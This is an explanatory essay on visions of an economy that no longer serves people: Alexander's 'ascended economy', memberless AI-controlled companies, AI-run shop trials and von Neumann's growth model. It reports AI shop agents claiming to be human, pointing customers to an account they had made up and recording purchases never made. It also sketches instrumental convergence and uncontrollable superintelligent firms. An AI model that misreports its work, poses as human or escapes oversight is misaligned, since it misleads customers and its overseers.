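# Visions before 2019 of a machine economy that no longer serves human consumers

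## The texts and the three claims they make

Between 1993 and the first days of 2018, several writers described an economy, or a kind of company, that runs for its own sake and no longer for the people who set it up. The fullest version comes from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), he imagined algorithm-run banks lending to algorithm-run companies, which make goods for other such companies, and so on without end. These companies dig mines, lay roads and railways, and build factories that make robots for whichever company needs more robot workers. The economy shows the usual signs of growth, but no person buys anything from it. Alexander judged it "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". He called it an "ascended economy", one whose activity is so far removed from human control that it no longer relates to human wants.

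The British philosopher Nick Land and the science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross also belong to this history. People often mention the four authors together, but their texts make different claims, and two of the texts do not describe an economy without consumers.

### The four authors and their texts

Nick Land wrote the earliest of these texts while lecturing in philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he resigned in 1998. His essays from those years are collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), edited by Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier. "Machinic Desire" appeared in an academic journal in 1993, and Land presented "Meltdown" at Warwick in May 1994 and published it in 1997. "Machinic Desire" already contains his central image, that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by something artificial and intelligent (quoted in Matthew d'Ancona's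 *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*). Two later pieces present the idea more soberly. *Teleoplexy*, which Urbanomic published in a 2014 anthology, is named after Land's word for the self-reinforcing and apparently purposeful growth of capital. *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, from May 2017, summarizes the school of thought he helped to found. In his version, the only way to deal with capitalism's runaway growth is to go further into it.

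Alexander came to the subject through *Book Review: Age of Em*, published on 28 May 2016, in which he reviewed a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson. An em, short for "emulation", is a human brain that has been scanned and simulated neuron by neuron on a computer. In Hanson's book, a firm can copy its best worker a thousand times, so wages fall to the cost of renting the hardware, and the remaining biological humans live off their savings as a small, extremely rich aristocracy. Alexander saw a resemblance to Land's ideas, though he said he might be misreading Land. In a few paragraphs he sketched where such an economy might end up, and he called the end point "Nick Land's Ascended Economy". Many readers questioned the idea, and within days he expanded the passage into the essay of that name, which he described more cautiously as "inspired by" Land.

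Alexander reprinted the passage in the essay as "slightly edited for clarity", but the edits changed its content. In the review, the company has no human shareholders, and by the last step there are no humans left, because keeping them is not economically efficient. The essay drops that sentence and replaces the owners with an algorithm-controlled venture capital fund. Alexander then asks whether people wouldn't still be there as investors and as the customers everyone is eventually trying to please. In the review he called the machine economy "the natural end of the economic system", but in the essay he wrote that he did not think the future would be like this, because superintelligent AI would probably burst out of some laboratory before anyone had built an economy around it. Citations of "Alexander's ascended economy" may refer to either version.

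The other two texts came out within weeks of each other. BuzzFeed News published Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* on 18 December 2017, in a group of pieces on the forces that had shaped the year. Stross gave a talk at the 34th Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig on 27 December, according to its programme. He posted the text on his blog in January 2018 as *Dude, you broke the future!* When a commenter asked who had copied whom, Stross replied that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the talk and had been writing about the theme since 2010. The talk is about present-day companies, but Stross had also written the stranger scenario as fiction in his novel *Accelerando*, which Alexander mentions in his review. In the novel, posthuman beings run a barely comprehensible "Economy 2.0" and humans hang about at its edges.

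Alexander disliked Chiang's essay. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he granted that corporations and future AIs might resemble each other but denied that this was a reason to dismiss the danger from AI.

### Economic terms

Final consumption means goods and services that people buy for their own use, such as a family's car, a haircut or a week's groceries. Intermediate goods are what one firm buys from another and uses up in production, such as the steel and battery cells that go into the car. Investment is spending on things that last and help to make other things, such as a factory, a robot or a road. The category can depend on how the buyer uses the object, so a van counts as investment when a plumber buys it for work and as consumption when a family buys it for holidays.

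People normally invest so that they can consume more later. Land opens "Teleoplexy" with this idea, which he takes from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. Böhm-Bawerk described capitalist production as "roundabout" because it diverts resources from immediate consumption into better productive equipment. On the ordinary view, this detour ends when someone consumes what the equipment helped produce. Land is interested in the detour itself and in the possibility that it keeps getting longer.

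National accounts treat these categories differently. To avoid counting the steel twice, once as steel and once inside the car, statisticians leave intermediate goods out of gross domestic product. They include investment, however. For an economy with no government and no foreign trade, the sum is

Y = C + I

where Y is total output, C is consumption and I is investment. Nothing in the arithmetic requires C to be large. If nearly all output went into new mines and new robots, Y could rise year after year while C shrank towards zero, which is why Alexander could say that his pointless economy would show every sign of growth. The equation is bookkeeping, though, and leaves open whether firms would go on investing with no consumer in prospect.

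Alexander mistakenly wrote in the review that most consumers are already companies, governments and organizations rather than individuals. Companies are large buyers, but under the definitions used here, a company that buys steel is not a consumer, because it buys the steel expecting to sell something further along the chain. Even when firms trade heavily with each other, every such chain can still end at a household.

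A shareholder owns part of a company, which brings a claim on part of the profits and usually a vote on who runs the business. Pension funds and other companies can hold shares, so a firm may have no people on its register of owners and still belong to people indirectly, through one or more other organizations.

### AI terms

Superintelligence means an AI that far surpasses people at practically every intellectual task. Chiang objects that the notion is too poorly defined to support any particular fear, because one could as well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans to understand. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what people want. Alexander's essay uses an older term for this goal, "Friendly AI".

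The standard example of failed alignment is the paperclip maximizer. Stross describes it as an AI whose one priority is the number of paperclips in the universe. It can improve itself but cannot change its goal, so it eventually tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, regardless of the effect on the humans who designed it. Chiang uses strawberries instead, an example he takes from the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had told *Vanity Fair* about an AI that sets out to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. The AI has no malice toward humans in either story, and their extinction is a side effect.

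Instrumental convergence is the usual explanation for why a paperclip machine and a strawberry machine would behave so similarly. Agents with quite different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because more energy, raw material and money help with almost any project, and an agent achieves nothing once it is switched off. Stross applies the term to business. A company may make electric cars or beer or sell life insurance, but without revenue it goes bust or a larger company takes it over, so all companies pursue revenue.

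### Three claims

Alexander's thought experiment follows a single battery maker through several steps, and the momentum makes it easy to miss that the subject changes on the way. The company swaps its staff for machines. Its batteries, which used to go into a parent's car, then go into trucks that haul raw materials. Finally every company is like this, and the whole arrangement has no point. Those steps contain three claims:

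- **Automation:** a firm can run without people.
- **Closed loop:** firms can live by selling only to other machine firms.
- **Alien purpose:** the system as a whole serves an end that is not a human end.

The automation claim can be true while the other two are false. A car maker with no workers or managers that sells its cars to families is still producing for final consumption, and the families' wants still decide what it makes. Alexander describes a purer case, an investment fund made entirely of software. A client sends it money and, with luck, gets a larger sum back a couple of years later. No human is involved in between, but the fund still works for the client. News of an unstaffed factory or a self-managing fund is therefore evidence about automation, but little evidence about where the chain of production ends.

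The closed-loop claim concerns who buys a firm's output. A robot manufacturer with thousands of human engineers could in principle sell everything it makes to unstaffed factories, so an individual firm can fit this claim without fitting the automation claim. A complete loop, in which a set of firms supply one another with everything they need and sell nothing to people, could not have paid workers. They would spend their wages on food and rent, and somebody would have to produce the food and housing, so production would again serve human consumers. A complete loop therefore requires automation, or at least the absence of paid workers, but automation does not bring about a loop.

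Alexander, who named the ascended economy, was fairly sure of automation but unsure of the closed loop. He could imagine two companies trading steel for mining robots forever, but he thought such a loop would form only by accident. He reasoned that the earliest companies had to sell to people and the next could sell to those companies, so each new layer should exist because of human demand somewhere below it.

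An economy in which automated firms trade only with one another can still serve human purposes. Suppose that a group of these firms spends fifty years building mines and robots for one another and sells nothing to any person, on the instructions of owners who want a city at the end. This is Böhm-Bawerk's detour on a large scale, and its purpose is still human. Alexander imagines a harder case, in which a wealthy philanthropist sets up an automated charity with a fixed preference for mathematical research. He counts that preference as nonhuman, although a human chose it, but one could just as reasonably call it a human purpose that a machine carries out. How far an economy has moved away from human purposes therefore depends partly on how such cases are classified.

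In Stross and Chiang, an alien purpose does not require automation or a loop either. Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs", but these AIs have customers and employees, and a company keeps each employee only as long as that person performs the assigned task. When he describes the car, oil and road-building industries together as something close to a paperclip maximizer, the more than a million people who die on the roads each year are casualties of a drive "to sell you a new car". These industries still sell to human buyers, and Stross objects to what the selling does to everyone. Chiang writes that "Corporations don't operate autonomously", and he notes that Google, Facebook and Amazon escape antitrust action because they do not raise prices for consumers.

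Stross and Chiang are cautious even in their claims about corporate purpose. Stross allows that a company has several agendas at once, including the desires of whoever is currently in charge, and Chiang hopes that companies can learn to recognise the consequences of their behaviour and practise capitalism differently. They describe corporations whose goals have become separate from the public good, which is a weaker claim than saying that those goals are not human at all.

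Land makes the strong version of the claim. In his account, commerce and industry excite each other in a circuit that grows in order to grow. Mankind is its "temporary host", and "Its only purpose is itself." He treats automation as a tendency, expecting the circuit to become more automatic as it tightens. But in the 2017 introduction he does not explain who buys what from whom, and he gives no argument about whether firms could survive without human customers.

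Alien purpose is also easy to confuse with two related ideas. One is the fear of a world without anybody in it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "Disneyland with no children" in a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex Abridged. That fear is about whether any being is left to benefit, but an economy could serve alien ends while billions of people lived on its margins. The other is the judgment that such an economy would be bad. Alexander thought it a dystopia and reported that Land did not. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson separated the question of what would happen in the em civilization from the question of its value, on which he claimed less expertise.

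## A company with no people in it

An ascended corporation is a company whose workers, managers and investors are all machines. In the Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander called these "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists". This description does not include customers, so such a company may still sell to families.

### The battery maker

Alexander starts his story with a battery company full of people who want different things, then removes them one by one. The inventor believes that technology can improve the human race. The workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother at the end of the supply chain wants a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but all these people want something from it that has little to do with profit for its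 own sake.

The company first replaces its inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that produces many candidate designs, keeps the ones that score best on some test, and mixes and varies them to make the next batch. The company doesn't have to pay the program a salary, and the program can work through far more designs than a person can, so the company gets better batteries for less money. But it loses the inventor's wish to do people some good. He might have held back a battery that was cheap to make but poisonous to throw away, while the algorithm would reject it only if someone had made disposal part of the score.

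Robots then replace the workers, and the company saves their wages. Alexander thought this was the least strange part of the story, because many industries had already done it. Without the workers, the factory no longer supports any families, and no one on the factory floor can object to an order or go on strike.

A superintelligent algorithm for running businesses replaces the chief executive. The company gains from better decisions and from no longer funding the executive's yacht. When managers serve themselves at the owners' expense, economists call the loss an agency cost, and shareholders already pay for boards, audits and bonus schemes to reduce it. The executive's purpose was selfish, but Alexander still counts it among the purposes lost, because a yacht, like a child's soccer practice, is something a person wants outside the business.

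Companies make all three replacements to cut costs. The owners can order them and keep the savings, and a rival that refuses to follow has higher costs and may go under. This process can produce a company without people even if nobody wants one.

Alexander's wording changes when he reaches the owners and the customers. The company "fires" its inventor, its employees and its chief executive, but he asks the reader to "imagine" that an algorithm-controlled venture capital fund owns it and that there are no soccer moms anymore. The change makes sense, because a company saves nothing by having a different owner. He does explain why software might take over investment funds. Hedge fund managers get rich by keeping part of the gains, so a fund without managers could pay its clients more. But that saving is only a reason to replace the managers. The fund would still be investing its clients' retirement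 savings, and lower fees give nobody a reason to hand over their shares to a machine. Alexander himself thought that any chain of owners should end in people, though he added "is this right?"

Cost-cutting explains the missing customers even less well, because a company that drops a customer loses a sale instead of saving a wage. The battery maker would switch from family cars to trucks that haul raw materials only if the truck operators paid more, and what they can pay depends on who buys the products made from those materials. Alexander needs an argument about demand to remove the mother's errand, which is the last human purpose in the story.

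### The DAO and the machine investor

Alexander had in mind the decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, as a way to automate ownership and management. He had been reading about Ethereum, though he admitted he did not know much about it. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly without a central bookkeeper. Besides payments, the ledger can hold programs, which the network runs as written. A DAO is a group that puts its rules and treasury into such a program.

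The best-known example in the spring of 2016 was an investment fund called The DAO. People bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency. Anyone could propose a project, the token holders voted, and the program paid the projects that won. The fund raised 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million, in about a month, according to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It had no chief executive, but it did have people in it. Thousands held votes, and a small group of "curators" chosen by the founders decided which proposals went to a vote.

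Alexander wondered why anyone would want a democratic venture fund, but he found the arrangement interesting because software might replace the voters. A group that advertised on his blog was trying to make investment decisions by machine learning. If it succeeded, he reasoned, some programmer would eventually connect its software to a fund like The DAO. The software would choose the investments, and the program on the blockchain would hold the money and make the payments. Companies owned by such a fund, with robots for workers and software for managers, would be ascended corporations.

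On 17 June 2016, less than three weeks after the essay, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, close to a third of the fund and worth more than $50 million. Because of a flaw, the program paid departing members their share before reducing their balance. The attacker used a second program that requested another payment each time it received one, so the fund kept paying against an unchanged balance. Under The DAO's rules, the money then had to stay in a new sub-fund for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software, which moved the ether to an account where the token holders could reclaim it. On 20 July most of the people who ran Ethereum's computers adopted the change. A minority refused, on the principle that the code should stand as written, and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic.

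This episode tests one of Alexander's more confident claims, that ascended corporations would be nearly impossible to regulate because they would run on cryptocurrency and across national borders. His example was an automated Uber, a ride-sharing app that takes payment in Bitcoin, keeps a little from each fare, and offers that money to anybody who will lend it computing power. He wrote that the government could arrest the programmer but could not destroy the company without arresting every driver and passenger. The DAO was less independent than that, because it ran on other people's computers, and those people overrode its code within five weeks. They had an unusually strong motive, though, since so many of them had money in the fund. When a fault in another program froze more than 500,000 ether in November 2017, Ethereum's users could not agree on a rescue and the money stayed frozen.

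Governments have had mixed results. The Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in its 2017 report that The DAO's tokens were securities, so anyone selling such tokens had to follow ordinary investment law. In 2023 a federal court in California ordered Ooki DAO, a trading platform whose founders had handed it over to token holders hoping to escape regulators, to pay about $640,000 and shut down its website. Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that mixes users' coins to hide their origin, fits Alexander's prediction better. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022, but it kept running because its programmers had given up the power to change it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, since unchangeable code that nobody controls is not anyone's property. Prosecutors had more success against the programmers. A Dutch court convicted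 one of them in 2024, and a New York jury convicted another on one of three charges in 2025.

A coin mixer, however, only has to change entries in a ledger. Alexander's taxi company needs cars on public streets, and a city could ruin the service by fining enough drivers, without arresting them all. The more a company deals in physical goods, as a battery maker does, the more places an official can stop it.

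### Companies without members

A battery maker also needs land, supply contracts and the right to sue a supplier who fails to deliver. A program can hold none of these in its own name, because the law does not treat it as a person. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a program can hold them through a company, which the law does treat as a person.

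Bayern's technique relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business. Its owners, called members, sign an operating agreement that sets out how the company makes decisions, and state law gives them wide freedom over its terms. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) argued that such an agreement can give legal effect to the states of an algorithm. A founder sets up an LLC, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program directs, transfers some money to the company, and then resigns as its only member. This leaves an LLC with no members that only software controls, at least in its internal governance, as Bayern (2021) set out in *In the Company of Robots*. The program gains no rights of its own. The company owns land and signs contracts, and the program determines what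 the company does. The program does not have to be intelligent, so a short script that reorders snacks would be enough.

The founder's resignation is the step most open to challenge. Under the model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Others disagree, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, whose "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2018) rejects the idea that LLC law already gives software an indirect route to legal personhood. Courts may also be reluctant to read a rule about a temporary vacancy as permission for a permanent one.

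Bayern (2019) thought it mattered little whether a company had no members at all. He asked how such a company would differ from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously and so have no power in practice. He also pointed to the internal affairs doctrine, under which American courts apply the law of a company's home state to its internal governance. One permissive state would then be enough for companies with no members to operate in the others. In Cambridge University Press's interview *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he granted that everything in law is subject to dispute. But he thought regulators would find these structures very hard to prevent, because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways for an organizer to reach the same result.

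Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, agreed that the technique worked and found it alarming. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) he extended it from American LLCs to most types of company in most countries. He expected companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human competitors would be greatest. He thought governments could do little about them because companies can easily move their registration, states compete to attract them, and American authorities often do not know who controls the companies they register.

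One difficulty with LoPucki's argument about crime is that a criminal program might do better without registering, since registration gives a company an address for lawsuits and puts its assets within reach of a court. LoPucki thought the legal identity would be worth having anyway, because it would let a program pass as an ordinary business. An ascended corporation could be an LLC, which can own a factory but can lose it in court, or a program on a blockchain, which is hard to seize but can own little apart from cryptocurrency.

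Since July 2021 Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs, including those managed by an algorithm, though the statute as passed required their code to be updatable. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence. These bans may not cover Bayern's technique, which makes the company the legal person and claims no legal status for the program. A disclosure rule would affect it more directly. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report the individuals who ultimately own or control them, and a company run only by software would have struggled to comply. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the gap that LoPucki had described largely reopened.

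### Shops with an AI in charge

A script that reorders snacks may be able to legally control a company, but it cannot run one that faces unfamiliar problems. Alexander wrote in 2016 that algorithms could not yet make many difficult business decisions. Since 2025, public trials have tested whether AI models can. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, has organised most of them. Y Combinator, which invested in the firm, describes the firm's goal in its profile *Andon Labs* as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The firm says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it uses real deployments to expose safety problems before they can do widespread harm.

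The series began with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in a post also called *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and keep its balance from falling below zero.

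Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to anyone who argued for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Around 1 April 2025, it claimed to be a person and offered to deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius for the job, but thought that many of the failures could be fixed with better tools and instructions.

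A second report under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covered the months up to December. Claudius now ran on newer models and had a customer database and a record of what each item had cost. It had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic also tried the replacement for a chief executive that Alexander had imagined, putting a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents talked at length about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspected that the shop had become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind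 spots.

The results also improved partly because the customers, Anthropic's staff, had grown tired of haggling. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal*, who had not, talked their own AI-run machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to premises open to the public, giving an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose books, candles and prints to sell, and hired the staff. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By mid-August the shop had sold some goods but made no profit, as Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired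 its first human worker*. A Slashdot headline in September described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

A café run by an agent named Mona opened in Stockholm the same month. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) adds that it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of that window, the model has no record of having placed it.

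By June the café had 18,486 kronor left of the 300,000 (about $28,000) it had started with, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Some of the money had gone on setting up the business. Andon Labs had meanwhile replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models manage the café. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café was still unprofitable in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

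That comparison matters for Alexander's argument, in which each replacement pays for itself. At ten sales a day, though, almost any manager would cost too much, and plenty of human-managed cafés lose money in their first year. Without a similar human-managed café for comparison, the loss is weak evidence of whether Mona does the job worse than a person would. The ordering errors are better evidence, because an ordinary manager would remember buying the napkins.

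People still did much of the work in all these businesses. In the first office shop, Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge and, without Claudius's knowledge, acted as its wholesaler. Baristas make the coffee in Stockholm, and in San Francisco attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, as Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, acknowledges this. He speaks of zero human "decision-makers", which does not exclude human workers, and he joked that nobody has yet found a software interface for a coffee maker, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

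Even the claim about decision-makers needs qualifying. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had no means of payment and had to check with a person before each purchase. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. In San Francisco, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Stan also noted that Andon Labs is the legal employer of all the staff and guarantees their pay. Andon Labs also supplied the money and signed the lease, so the owner's place in Alexander's list is still occupied, as is the customer's.

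In Alexander's story, robots replace the workers before an algorithm replaces the chief executive. The trials have reversed that order. In Stockholm the manager is software, and the barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, got his job by answering an advertisement it wrote. The software passed over applicants with doctorates in favor of someone who could make coffee. When Grzelczak pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, it agreed to end the practice. A company like this has automated its management but still depends on a worker who wants to earn a living and who notices problems on site.

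In June 2026 Petersson estimated that the complete replacement of people was zero years away for a vending machine business, perhaps two for a company like Walmart and perhaps five for health care. He warned established firms that the danger would come from new competitors with "basically" no humans in them, the same competitive pressure that drives Alexander's story. The later months of Project Vend give some support to his estimate for vending machines, although people still filled the machines. His estimate for Walmart is much harder to reconcile with a café that was running out of money that same month. Before the conference where he spoke, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* had tested another of his agents by asking it to buy supplies. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before.

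### Alexander's doubts

Alexander never offered the ascended corporation as his main forecast. He took most of his assumptions from Hanson's *Age of Em*: human-level AI arrives, the economy grows fast, and there is no near-term intelligence explosion, in which an AI suddenly improves itself far beyond human ability. He dropped Hanson's idea that copies of human minds would do much of the work. Under these assumptions, he thought the world would end up with something like an ascended economy. But he did not believe the assumption that there would be no explosion, so he expected superintelligence to come first.

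If he was wrong about that, he thought the first years might go well. Governments or charities could give every citizen a few shares in the machine companies. The trouble would start when the companies became superintelligent. He thought this had some advantages over a sudden intelligence explosion, since people could see the danger coming and many systems would approach superintelligence at about the same time. Researchers might then have a better chance of solving alignment. But by then the companies would be encrypted, unregulated and smarter than anyone who might try to control them.

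The trials since 2025 bear on his timing. Companies have put AI models in charge of hiring and purchasing while those models still lose track of their own orders, so the commercial use of AI managers has begun well before superintelligence. The slower path he thought unlikely would have to begin this way. However, the trials involve only a handful of small shops, and his prediction was about whether an AI-run economy or superintelligence would be completed first.

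## Can machines produce only for other machines?

A battery company that has fired everyone can still sell batteries to families. To take the families out of the story, Alexander needed firms that could live entirely on one another's orders. Slate Star Codex has the smallest possible example. One company takes in steel and turns out mining robots. Another takes in mining robots and turns out steel. Each sells its product either for money or for the other company's product, if that is cheap enough. Alexander thought the two could settle into a stable loop and fill the universe with steel and mining robots, whether or not anybody else wanted them. (Real robots would mine iron ore, and someone would have to smelt it, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

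He gave no numbers, and without numbers it is impossible to tell whether such a loop would grow, stand still or run down.

### Steel and robots

Suppose each robot mines 3 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out, and a new robot takes 2 tonnes to build. A hundred robots mine 300 tonnes in the first year, enough for 150 new robots. Those mine 450 tonnes, enough for 225. The stock grows by a factor of 1.5 every year, and after ten years there are nearly 5,800 robots.

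Now let people take a share c of the steel for cars and bridges. The yearly growth factor becomes

1.5 × (1 − c)

If people take a fifth of the steel, the loop still grows by 20% a year. If they take a third, 200 of the 300 tonnes remain, just enough to replace the 100 worn-out robots. If they take more than a third, the loop shrinks. At 40%, for example, it loses a tenth of its robots every year.

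Human customers therefore slow the growth of this loop. If they have been taking a fifth of the steel and then disappear, the robot company can buy the 60 tonnes they used to get, and growth rises from 20% to 50%. Bad technology can make the loop die out even when people take none of the steel. If a new robot takes 4 tonnes, the 300 tonnes from the first hundred robots make only 75 new ones, the next year's output makes 56, and after ten years about six are left.

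The same limit appears in the price of a robot. The steel company will pay only less than 3 tonnes for a robot, because the robot will mine only 3 tonnes in its lifetime. The robot company needs more than the 2 tonnes it uses to build one. Any price between 2 and 3 tonnes gives both companies a profit. If a robot took 4 tonnes to build, no price would suit both companies and they would stop trading.

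The problem looks easier than it is with only two goods. Suppose each robot also needs a control chip, and a robot working in a chip factory makes 6 chips a year. The best split of a hundred robots is then 80 in the mine, producing steel for 120 new robots, and 20 in the chip factory, producing 120 chips. Growth falls from 50% to 20%. If a robot could make only 3 chips a year, the loop would stop growing, and with 2 it would shrink. Producing lubricant, electricity, spare parts and the machines that make the chips would take still more robots away from the mine.

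Alexander knew his example left all this out. He called the real economy "a zillion times more complex" and said he didn't understand it well enough to judge whether a whole economy could sustain itself as a closed loop like this. But he added that one such loop would be enough. Compound growth gives his remark some support, since a loop that starts as a millionth of the economy and grows by 50% a year would overtake everything else in about 37 years if everything else grew by 3% a year.

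Over those 37 years, however, the loop needs more and more ore, land and power, and people own most of these. If the owner of an ore field takes a third of the steel as a royalty, the loop grows as slowly as if drivers took that third for cars. To grow at full speed, the loop would have to own its resources or get them from someone who asks for very little in return.

### Von Neumann's growth model

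The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the general case, with any number of goods and any number of ways to make them. His paper appeared in German in 1937 and in English translation in 1945, as "A Model of General Economic Equilibrium".

In his model, production consists of processes. Each process uses up certain amounts of goods at the start of a period and yields certain amounts at the end. One table, A, lists the inputs of every process and another, B, lists the outputs. A list of numbers, x, gives the scale at which each process runs. The economy can grow by a factor α if the output of every good is at least α times the amount that went in:

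xB ≥ αxA

The fastest possible growth is the largest α for which some choice of x meets this condition. The steel and robot loop turns 2 tonnes of steel into 3 tonnes in a year, so its α is 1.5. When the chip factory is added, the best choice of x is the 80 to 20 split, and α falls to 1.2.

Von Neumann also solved for prices and the interest rate. Under competition, no process can earn more than the interest rate, and he proved that in equilibrium this rate equals the growth rate. In the robot loop, a lender who advances 2 tonnes of steel can ask for at most 3 tonnes back a year later, so the interest rate is 50%, the same as the growth rate.

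Von Neumann's model includes people only as workers. He counted their food and other necessities as inputs, alongside fuel, and assumed that producers reinvest everything left over. The economy therefore grows as fast as it can, because any consumption beyond what people need to work would slow it down. Replacing the workers with robots and their food with electricity would change the entries in the model's tables but leave the mathematics the same.

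An economy can in principle expand year after year with no final consumption. Von Neumann's proof of this depends on strong assumptions, including that natural resources never run short and that doubling every input doubles every output. It also leaves open whether any real set of machines could make all of its own inputs with some left over, which engineers would have to settle for each good.

An economy in which machines produce only for other machines may still serve someone's distant goal. In 1958 the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow argued that planners with such a goal should usually stay close to von Neumann's path of fastest growth for most of the time and turn towards the goal only near the end. They compared this to a driver on a long journey who goes out of the way to reach a turnpike, or toll motorway. Owners who want a city in fifty years might therefore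 spend the first forty running the same mines and robot factories as an economy that serves nobody. Someone who studied only the flow of goods in those years could not tell which of the two economies it was.

### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Economists had argued about an economy of this kind decades before von Neumann's paper. *Tugan Baranovsky on Marx and on Ethical Socialism* (Burlamaqui, 2025) describes Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky as perhaps the first Russian economist to win an international reputation. He argued that production creates its own market, in a theory he published in Russian in 1894 and more fully in German in 1901. He was replying to the many critics of capitalism who believed it would break down from overproduction, because workers were too poor to buy what they made.

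Tugan-Baranovsky based his proof on tables from the second volume of Marx's *Capital*, which divide industry into two departments. One makes means of production, such as coal and machines, and the other makes consumer goods. In Marx's tables, both departments grow every year because capitalists reinvest part of their profits. Tugan-Baranovsky changed the figures and found that the tables still balanced when consumption fell. If the branches of industry expand in the right proportions, they buy each other's new output, so total demand can rise while people consume less.

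Tugan-Baranovsky took this to its extreme in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. Machines replace every worker except one, who keeps the apparatus running. The capitalists live on the consumer goods it makes. If they would rather accumulate, they can cut their own consumption too, and coal and iron then go into producing more coal and iron each year until the deposits run out. Tugan-Baranovsky granted that this might look like utter nonsense but insisted that it was true. His economy is very similar to Alexander's, except that it has one worker and no computers.

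The Marxist revolutionary Rosa Luxemburg rejected both Tugan-Baranovsky's proof and his conclusion in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She wrote that he had copied Marx's table with different numbers, then treated the fact that the arithmetic worked as evidence of how capitalism behaves. On paper, she argued, accumulation of that kind can continue indefinitely. She also pointed out that the total wage bill falls by 25% a year in his most striking table, while it was rising in every capitalist country.

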